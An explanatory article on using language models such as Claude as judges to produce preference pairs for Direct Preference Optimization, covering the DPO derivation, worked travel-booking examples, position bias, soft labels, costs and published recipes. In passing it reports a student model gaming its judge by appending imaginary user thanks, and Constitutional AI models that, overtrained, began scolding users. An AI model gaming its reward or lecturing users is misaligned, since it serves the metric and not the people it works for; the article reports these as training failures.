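# Using a Language Model such as Claude to Generate Preference Comparisons for DPO

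## What are preference comparisons, expert rollouts and oracle labels?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The model assigns a probability to every response it could give, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a model of what people prefer, then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it.

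People labeled the early preference datasets. Most DPO now uses labels from a strong language model, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer shows a model such as Anthropic's Claude two responses, asks which is better, and records the answer. The model that labels is called the judge, and the model that trains on its labels is called the student. The judge's labels replace something more expensive or more reliable, usually an expert's demonstration or an oracle's verdict.

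### One trip, three kinds of supervision

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent (a language model that clicks and types on websites) to book travel. The task is to book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon, leaving on a Friday, with one checked bag, for at most $600 in total. The agent makes two attempts. Attempt A ends with a $580 fare that includes the bag. Attempt B ends with a $540 fare, but the airline adds $75 for the bag at checkout, so the trip costs $615.

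An expert rollout is a complete run through the task by a competent human or model, including every search, click and form entry from the first page to the confirmation. Developers train on rollouts by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student model learns to reproduce the expert's run token by token. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the SFT loss as the average of −log π(y|x) over the expert's responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the student gives response y to prompt x. They say the expert is typically a person but sometimes a large model such as GPT-4. SFT does not use attempts A and B, so the student sees no examples of what to avoid.

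An oracle label records which of the two attempts actually scores higher. Here a short script could add up the charges on the confirmation page and compare the total with $600. Attempt A passes and attempt B fails, so A is the chosen response.

A judge's label has the same form, but it comes from a language model that has read the two attempts. A judge that adds the bag fee picks A, but one that only compares $540 with $580 picks B. Whether the label comes from a judge or an oracle, the resulting preference comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the oracle pick the same response.

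An expert rollout of forty steps gives the student forty actions to copy, whereas a preference label on a pair carries a single bit. The rest of the information in a comparison has to come from the two attempts, so some model must already be able to make an attempt worth choosing. A whole attempt can serve as a "response", even when it runs over many pages. *Agent Q* (2024) applied DPO to sequences of web actions and raised one model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 28.6% to 37.5%.

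This literature uses the word "oracle" loosely. In the strictest usage it refers to the true reward, the quantity that defines success. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward, and they used "oracle" for a reinforcement learning run that trained directly on this score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) takes its oracle comparisons from the true objective in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and compares them with the judgments of a language model, which agreed on 60 to 69% of pairs during training. A fixed rule can also serve as the oracle. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) ranks a video-game character that reaches the right jump pad above one that reaches a different pad, and both above one that reaches none. For code, the rule is often a set of unit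 tests.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a sentiment classifier, but converts its scores into a probability that one text is preferred to the other. An oracle label sampled from this probability will sometimes favour the lower-scoring text.

Other studies use "oracle" for something much weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses the majority vote of three other language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as its "oracle judges". *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 family for what it calls oracle-style labelling. A high agreement rate with this kind of oracle shows that models resemble one another, but not that they are right. Human panels fall somewhere in between. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, two raters agreed 65% of the time if both summaries came from strong systems,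 and 87% of the time if one system was plainly worse. So a judge that matches a single human rater on 70% of close calls may be doing as well as a second human. The only definition that covers all these cases is that an oracle is whatever source of labels a given study treats as correct.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train on comparisons, one needs an account of how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

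$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

The assumption that answers fit on a single scale can fail. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three raters, each consistent, whose pooled votes favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, by two to one each time. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. Anyone who pools labels from several judges can run into this problem.

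RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the student, written π, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the student's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because without a penalty the student may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

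DPO reaches a solution of this problem without the reward model and without the trial and error. The derivation takes four steps.

1. **Solve for the best student.** Writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Maximising that is the same as minimising the average of log[π / (π_ref · e^{r/β})]. If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would itself be a KL divergence, and its minimum would lie where the two distributions coincide. Dividing by a normalising constant Z(x) makes it one. The best student is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

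$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

2. **Turn the equation round.** Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the student:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. **Substitute into Bradley-Terry.** That model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels.

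4. **Fit the labels.** Replace the ideal student π* with the actual one, π_θ, whose parameters θ training can adjust, and choose the parameters that make the recorded labels as likely as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

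Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. The whole loss takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture.

After the last step, the actual student no longer has to take the reweighted form of step 1, so a minimiser of the DPO loss need not solve the RLHF problem, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Their toy case has three possible answers and one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A student that stops giving the second answer and moves most of its probability to the third, which was never compared, achieves the same minimal loss as one that settles on the first. Similarly, the travel agent could learn to avoid attempt B by doing some third thing that no judge evaluated. Coverage of the likely responses therefore matters even when the labels are accurate.

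### One pair by hand

Suppose that, partway through training with β = 0.1, booking attempt A has a log-ratio of +2, so the student is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. Booking attempt B has a log-ratio of −3, so the student is about a twentieth as likely as the reference model to produce it. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

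If the hasty judge does the labelling and everything else stays the same, B becomes the chosen attempt, the margin becomes −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.974. Training then lowers the loss by making the over-budget booking more probable.

Reversing the label also changes the size of the loss gradient, which determines each update. The gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which is 0.378 under the correct label and 0.622 under the reversed one. Rafailov and colleagues describe this weight as larger when the student ranks the pair wrongly, and they found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. But "wrongly" means "contrary to the label". The student ranked this pair correctly, so the false label gives it about 1.6 times the weight that the true label would.

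The DPO formula has no term for who supplied a label or how sure they were. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF has some protection against inconsistent labels because its separate reward model can smooth them over. DPO fits the given pairs directly and is highly sensitive to noise in them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that DPO was the most sensitive to label noise of the methods it compared.

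One remedy is to train on the probability that each response is better, instead of a label that picks one. Mistral does this in *Ministral 3* (2026), where a ranking model outputs the probabilities and the loss weights each possible preference by its probability. In the simplest version, if the ranker gave attempt A an 80% chance of being better, the loss would be 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574. This helps only if the ranker's probabilities are well calibrated, and Mistral adjusts them to improve their calibration.

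With β = 1, the margin for these log-ratios would be 5 and the loss 0.007, so further training would barely change the student. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios would have to differ by 50 to bring the loss that low. A small β therefore lets the student move far from the reference model, at the risk of over-optimising, while a large β keeps it close. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiment. Not all papers report β the same way. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which used OpenAI's DPO service, reports the reciprocal of the service's coefficient, so that larger values mean stronger pressure from the preferences.

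Each log-ratio in DPO compares the probability the student gives a response with the probability the reference model gives it. The reference model is normally the student as it was after SFT, before DPO. If there is no such model, Rafailov and colleagues make one by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so that the pairs are not far from what it would generate.

Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, training can improve how the student ranks two attempts without making it more likely to produce the better one. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen attempt and −6 for the rejected one also lie five apart, so they also give a loss of 0.474, but here the student has become less likely to produce the chosen attempt than it was before training. Lambert shows a training run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen responses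 can still drift down.

### Why developers want a substitute for experts

The obvious reason to use a model instead of people is money. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys for teaching and grading models. At that rate, a legal memo that takes three hours to write costs $1,200 as a training example. Ordinary comparisons cost far less, but they add up. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, estimates that a preference costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and under a cent from a model. For 100,000 pairs, that is $100,000 to $1 million or more for human preferences and less than $1,000 for a model's.

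*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that generating extra responses is relatively cheap while human labels are costly. Replacing the human labeller with a language model therefore removes most of the cost of collecting preference comparisons.

Human preference labels also take longer to obtain than a language model judge's. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and the data arrives in batches, with the buyer discarding much of the early data while the two sides agree on what to measure. A language model judge can relabel a whole dataset as soon as the developer has rewritten its instructions.

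There are also tasks that few people can demonstrate. Lambert holds that people and models can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Few people can draft a software licence that a specialist would sign, but more can notice that one of two drafts lacks a termination clause. This asymmetry is the main intellectual case for comparisons, and it predates AI judges. Rafailov and colleagues had already written that the field moved from demonstrations to preferences because judgements were easier to collect. The asymmetry is only a tendency, and it can fail even on easy material, as it did with the hasty judge that had both receipts in front of it.

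Synthetic preference labels are cheaper than human ones, but price alone doesn't settle the choice because the two fail in different ways. Lambert gives a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic data are less noisy but more biased. This matters for DPO because random mistakes partly cancel over many pairs, whereas a judge that always overlooks bag fees pushes the student in the same direction every time. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they don't regard the two as interchangeable.

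### Where DPO sits among today's training stages

DPO was once the obvious choice for anyone without a large engineering team, and the reasons still hold. According to Xiao and colleagues, it keeps two models in memory, while classic RLHF keeps four. The student model also doesn't generate any text during training.

It is less clear whether DPO trains models as good as those trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the original paper, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a later comparison on dialogue, which Zeng and colleagues cite, PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with the rest ties. GPT-4 judged both comparisons. The later result fits the theory better, since a student trained only on a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on responses outside it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reaching a model's full potential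 appears to require reinforcement learning.

Frontier developers now rely less on DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a standard open recipe from 2024 that ran from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. None of the 2026 frontier recipes it outlines lists DPO as a separate stage. Those recipes centre on large-scale reinforcement learning, and several train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one student. The student generates its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. Lambert thinks that DPO will get a developer to a solid model, but that most big laboratories have the staff to use methods that could produce a better one.

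DPO remains in regular use for models below the frontier. *WildTrace* (October 2026) still lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of post-training. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a small model, uses one pass of DPO after distillation from a teacher and before SFT and reinforcement learning.

*Ministral 3* uses an online variant of DPO, in which the current student produces both responses, a reward model ranks them, and the student trains on the new pair. Pairs that come from the student are called on-policy, and pairs from any other source are called off-policy. Mistral found online DPO significantly better than the offline version. In its reasoning models, online DPO is the last training stage, after reinforcement learning, and is used to improve conversation.

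*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding-oriented model from JetBrains that is trained without preferences. It goes from SFT straight to reinforcement learning because every prompt in its training set has an unambiguous programmatic check. When an oracle is that easy to run, a developer can train against it directly and has little need for a judge. This is nearly true of the travel task when the request is only about dates and costs. But if the traveller asks for "a pleasant itinerary", a script can't determine which attempt is better, and a comparison by a person or a model is the natural label.

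The boundary is not strict. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, uses DPO to improve reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieves, and treats the contrast between a better and a worse response as a training signal in its own right. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged part of the data, picking winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models.

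## How does a model label a pair of responses?

To collect preference comparisons from a language model, a developer gathers prompts and samples two or more responses to each. The developer writes instructions for the judge, the model that compares the responses, then sends it the responses and uses its answers to mark them as chosen or rejected. After filtering out doubtful pairs, the developer trains the student, the model being improved, on the rest. The choice of judge may matter less than the other steps. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an open post-training recipe, reports a test of five judges on the same 10,000 prompts and their responses. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Changing the data made a larger difference, with the team's own mix of pairs beating a standard public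 dataset by 1.8 points for a student with 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 points for one with 70 billion. All five judges were capable models, though, so the test doesn't show that a weak judge would be good enough.

### Prompts and candidate responses

New prompts seem to help more than new pairs on old prompts. *Tulu 3* took a public dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and paired the responses in more ways to get 383,000 pairs. On average, the trained model did no better than with 64,000 pairs. Adding new prompts did raise scores. Prompts that the student had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and the best mix contained both.

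The public dataset in that test was UltraFeedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17. They wanted to keep writing style from being mistaken for quality. If every good response came from GPT-4, a student model could lower its loss by copying GPT-4's phrasing. The pool includes several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style appears in both good and bad responses.

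The student can also write some of the responses. *Tulu 3* reports better results when some pairs include one response from the student than when other models write every response. For the travel agent, this means running the agent several times on the same booking, which is where attempts A and B came from.

### What the judge reads

A judging prompt for the travel task could read:

```
You are comparing two attempts by a web agent at the same task.

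Task: {task}
Attempt 1: {attempt_1}
Attempt 2: {attempt_2}

Add up every charge on each confirmation page, including baggage. Check the total, dates and route against the task. An attempt that breaks a stated requirement loses to one that meets them all, however cheap or polished it looks. If both meet every requirement, prefer the more convenient trip. Ignore the order of the attempts and the length of their messages.

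Explain your reasoning in two or three sentences. Then write a last
line that contains only 1 or 2.
```

The line about charges is meant to keep the judge from overlooking the bag, as the hasty judge did. The prompt still doesn't handle the case where both attempts cost more than $600. The judge has to name a winner anyway, so the student learns to prefer one failure to another. A developer who doesn't want such pairs can allow a third answer, 0, for when both attempts fail, and drop the pairs labeled 0.

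Gaps in the judge's instructions often show up during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 as both the judge and the model being trained. The trained model began ending its answers with thanks from an imaginary user. It stopped after they added a sentence telling the judge to count such continuations of the conversation as unhelpful.

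The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the length and quality of the student's responses. When the instructions asked only for helpfulness, responses averaged about 120 tokens. Asking the judge to favour short answers reduced this to about 90, and asking for very short ones reduced it to about 40. Human raters' average score fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26, only slightly above the 3.19 of the model before preference training.

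### One choice or separate scores

The travel prompt asks for a choice between two responses, which is the form that DPO needs. The alternative is to have the judge score each response, say from 1 to 5, and then compare the scores. Scoring takes fewer queries when there are many responses. Four responses make six pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes twelve queries, while scoring takes four, or one if the judge sees all the responses together. Scores also cannot form a cycle, whereas pairwise choices can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

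A five-point scale is coarse, so two good answers may both get a 4. A judge that scores responses in separate queries may also apply a slightly different standard each time. Cui and colleagues tried to limit this inconsistency by giving GPT-4 a written description of each score, requiring a rationale, and showing it all four responses at once.

Cui and colleagues also split quality into four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To test whether this helped, they trained one reward model on the average of the aspect scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same human preference data to both. The first model predicted human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for the second, and most of the difference came from one dataset. They acknowledge that the two kinds of score were also collected differently. GPT-4 saw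 all four responses together when it scored the aspects, but only one response at a time when it gave overall scores. The gain may come mostly from seeing the responses together rather than from scoring separate aspects.

Averaging scores across aspects can also produce the wrong label. Suppose a judge notices that attempt B is over budget and gives it 2 for instruction-following, but gives it 5 for each of the other three aspects because the agent explains the booking clearly and honestly. Attempt A meets the budget but ends with a curt message, so it gets 5 for instruction-following and 3, 4 and 4 for the rest. B averages 4.25 and A averages 4.00, so the over-budget trip becomes the chosen response. For a task with hard requirements, an overall verdict with an explicit priority rule is safer.

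### Position bias

The order in which a model reads two responses affects which one it prefers, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found in an early study of AI labelling. Suppose the model reads response A first and gives it a 0.70 probability of being the better one. The developer swaps the responses and asks again, and A now gets 0.48. Only the order changed, so the model must be favouring whichever response it reads first. If the developer had asked only once, they would have recorded either a fairly clear win for A or a narrow win for B, depending on the order.

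The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. Here the label is (0.70 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.59, a mild preference for A. If the judge adds 0.11 to whichever response comes first, averaging cancels the bias exactly. A judge that gives 0.95 to the first response regardless of its content gets an average of 0.50, which correctly indicates no preference between the responses.

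Guo and colleagues average in this way, and *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of AI labelling for open-ended chat, removes position bias even in its basic labelling procedure. Averaging doubles the number of queries. Asking once per pair in a random order avoids this and turns the bias into noise that partly cancels over many pairs. The bias would not cancel if the order depended on the source of the response. If the student's response always came first, for example, the bias would favour the student every time. A developer who needs only a winner can also keep just the pairs for which both orders give the same winner, which would discard the example pair.

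### Hard and soft labels

A soft label keeps the judge's probability, in this case 0.59, while a hard label records only which response won and so loses most of that information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that the judge does.

The two kinds of label also differ in how far they push the student. Write m for the DPO margin and p for the probability that the first response is better. The soft-label loss is

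$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, which means m = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.59, this is a margin of 0.36. With a hard label, p is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In the earlier worked example, the margin between attempts A and B had reached 0.5. A hard label would increase that margin, while the soft label would reduce it slightly.

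Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early large-scale use of AI labels, reports much better results with soft labels than with hard ones when the judge answered immediately. When the judge reasoned step by step, its reasoning usually ended by naming one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to 20–80% helped a little, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. These labels trained a separate preference model, since DPO did not yet exist, but the same arithmetic applies to the gap between that model's scores for the two responses. A label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.41, so no single comparison could change the model much.

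### Getting a soft label from Claude

The direct way to get a soft label is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.63 and "2" a probability of 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, the label is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. Guo and colleagues do this with PaLM 2. Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can do the same.

Developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software kit cannot get these probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation, the interface ignores requests for them and always leaves the corresponding field of the response empty. Anthropic directs developers to its native interface for several other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for token probabilities. A user of Google's developer forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that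 those models do not return token probabilities either, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

If token probabilities are unavailable, the developer can ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. If A wins seven of ten queries when it comes first and five of ten when it comes second, the label is 12/20 = 0.60. The standard error is about 0.11, so twenty queries cannot distinguish a mild preference from a tie. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about a hundred queries. This is less of a problem for training because the loss is linear in p, so even one randomly sampled verdict per pair pushes the student in the right direction on average, though with more noise. Using one verdict per pair works best with many different pairs, because a student that sees the same few pairs repeatedly can memorise the errors in their labels.

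Each verdict needs its own request because Anthropic allows only one answer per request through this interface. Claude 4.7 and later models also don't accept a temperature (the setting for randomness) below 1, so a developer cannot reduce the variation between repeated verdicts. A developer can instead ask Claude to state the probability that one response is better than the other. This takes one request for each order in which the responses are shown, but the developer should check the stated probabilities against pairs with known answers before using them as labels.

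The missing token probabilities would be less useful with the newest judges. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), reasoning is always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. After a judge has reasoned to a verdict, it is likely to put nearly all the probability on one label, as happened in *Constitutional AI*. The remaining uncertainty is whether the judge would choose the other response if it reasoned again, and only another query can measure that.

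Some older judging scripts write the beginning of the judge's answer so that the next token has to be 1 or 2. These scripts may also need changes, because Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error for such requests. Developers can instead use structured output, in which they specify the fields of the reply in advance, to get a verdict that a program can read.

### From verdicts to training pairs

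In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned scores into pairs by taking the response with the highest average score as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always taking the lowest-scoring response, because they wanted varied pairs and a harder training task. *Tulu 3* follows nearly the same rule but draws the rejected response only from those with a lower average, which rules out ties. Neither rule records the size of the gap between scores, so a response that scores 4.50 gets the same hard label against one at 4.25 as against one at 2.00.

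Removing pairs whose chosen response is flawed does not always improve the trained model. *Tulu 3* generated about 66,000 pairs from prompts with constraints that a program could check, and kept about 26,000 when it required the chosen response to satisfy them. In the other three fifths, the response that GPT-4o had rated highest failed this check, perhaps because all four responses did. Adding the filtered pairs raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints, by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average. The final training mix used the unfiltered set. Filtering probably helped little because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and a flawed response can still be clearly better than another.

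Developers also need to remove prompts that overlap with their tests. UltraFeedback includes every question from the TruthfulQA benchmark, so *Tulu 3* used a version without them.

The last step is training, for which *Tulu 3* uses a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response. This is meant to counter the preference that both people and models have for long answers. An early version of the student scored 55.7 on average. Ordinary DPO lowered that score to 55.2, while the best run with the length-normalised variant raised it to 57.3. The final run for the 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs.

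### From Constitutional AI to Tülu 3

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the researchers used 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. An early version of the student, already trained on its own revised answers, gave two responses to each prompt. The researchers then gave the judge the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, picked at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Using many principles made the resulting preference model more robust than using one.

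Reinforcement learning against that preference model produced assistants that crowdworkers judged significantly more harmless than ones trained with human labels. When trained for too long, some models scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for", so the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

UltraFeedback brought AI labelling to open models on a large scale. GPT-4 scored 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions and wrote a critique of each response. Tunstall and colleagues then used the scores to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters built on Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO for three passes through the preference pairs with β = 0.1. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and the project needed no human annotation. Without the fine-tuning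 stage, the base model did not learn to hold a conversation from DPO alone.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times Zephyr's size that Meta trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was still much weaker than the leading proprietary models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels used to train Zephyr and also graded MT-Bench, so some of Zephyr's lead may reflect GPT-4's preferences.

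*Tulu 3* scaled up this recipe and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on the same four aspects. The final mix has 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. About 20,000 of the pairs needed no judge, because the team had written the rejected response to break one of the prompt's requirements.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of GPT-4o's annotation at about $10,000, or under four cents per prompt for up to sixteen ratings. Pairwise labelling with a current Claude model could cost about a third less. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a query with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs 1.2 cents. Querying each pair in both orders would cost 2.4 cents, or about $6,500 for 271,409 pairs.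 Long agent transcripts or longer reasoning would raise the cost quickly.

### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Some recent projects still label their pairs in a single run before training, as Olmo 3 did with GPT-4.1, while Mistral moved the labelling into training. Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's performance without a judge by always preferring a small model's response to an even smaller model's.

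AI judges are also used in commercial products outside chat. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Ding et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that lets people choose what they want to see more or less of in a social media feed. The system uses DPO and an ensemble of model judges to align its recommendations with human judgement. The part that scores how well a post matches a user's stated wishes was 98.85% accurate in offline tests.

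When responses are hard to assess, researchers ask the judge for a written assessment as well as a verdict. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 assesses them as the expert. Opus can spend up to 32,000 tokens on reasoning before it writes a detailed report and gives a score. In this study, training directly on Opus's scores sets the upper limit on performance, but the researchers consider it impractical for real training. They instead give the reports to a second copy of Haiku, which does the routine scoring. The model being trained learns from scores rather than pairs, but a DPO developer could divide the work in the same way, with a strong model explaining its verdicts on a few pairs and a cheaper one labelling the rest.

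### Labelling while the student trains

Most of the DPO datasets described so far are offline, meaning that the labels exist before DPO begins. Attempt A is still better than attempt B later in training, but that label becomes less useful as the student changes. After a few thousand training steps, for example, the travel agent may always count the bag fee but have started booking overnight layovers to save money. The dataset has no pairs about layovers, and the agent would now hardly ever produce attempt B. If other models wrote the responses, they differ from what the student would write even at the first step. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned far lower probability to summaries by a PaLM 2 model than to its own.

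Online AI feedback resembles Mistral's online DPO, but a language model with written instructions picks the better of the student's two fresh responses. The update treats the responses and the label as fixed data, so the DPO loss stays the same. The updated student then writes the next two responses, which also helps with the toy case in which DPO moved probability onto a third answer that had never been compared. Once the student starts to give that answer, the labeling model can label it as the worse response.

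The main experiments used PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version, as the student and the large PaLM 2-L as the judge. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the offline student's win rate against the model it started from dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online student's kept rising. Human raters preferred the best online model's summaries 64% of the time and the best offline model's 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% on helpfulness, and 60% and 4% on harmlessness.

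In these comparisons, the offline student learned from human labels on old responses and the online student from AI labels on new ones, so both the labels and the responses differed. Guo and colleagues partly separated the two effects in another run, which kept the new responses but labelled them with a reward model fixed before training. That student won less than 30% of comparisons with the student trained on PaLM 2-L's labels, which suggests that new responses are not enough if the labeller cannot assess them. The online student also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, but its advantage remained among responses of similar length.

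The size of the judge mattered much more here than in Tülu 3's comparison. With PaLM 2-L as judge, the online student beat the offline one 82% of the time, according to Gemini Pro. It won 47% of the time with the smaller PaLM 2-S as judge, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the student. This may be because two samples from the same model resemble each other more than responses from different models do, which makes them harder for a weak judge to tell apart. A weak judge can still be useful. When PaLM 2-XS labelled pairs for the larger PaLM 2-S, the student beat its offline counterpart 59% of the time.

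Online labels are harder to reuse because they compare responses from one student at one point in its training. Guo and colleagues saw the student's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps, which took 256,000 labelled pairs. Labelling that many with Opus 5.5 at 2.4 cents a pair would cost about $6,100, and a second student would need new labels. Guo and colleagues also caution that good responses are harder to tell apart than poor ones, so it is uncertain how much a stronger student would gain.

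## Can a pair be built so that the better response is known in advance?

A developer who controls how two responses are generated can often tell which will be better before anyone reads them. The Tülu 3 pairs with deliberately flawed rejected responses were built this way. For the travel agent, one could run the agent twice on every booking, once with a reminder to add up the bag fees and once without, and always mark the run with the reminder as chosen. Some of those labels would be wrong, because the agent will sometimes find a better trip without the reminder. Random errors like these partly cancel out, but other consistent differences between the two runs don't. For example, if the reminder also makes the agent write longer messages, training on the pairs will also teach it to do that.

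### Editing the student's own answer

One way to keep the other differences small is to edit a single answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called CLAIR, or Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible, and the revision became the chosen response. In one pair, the student had counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number and kept the outline, but also added a flourish about Paris as a culinary capital.

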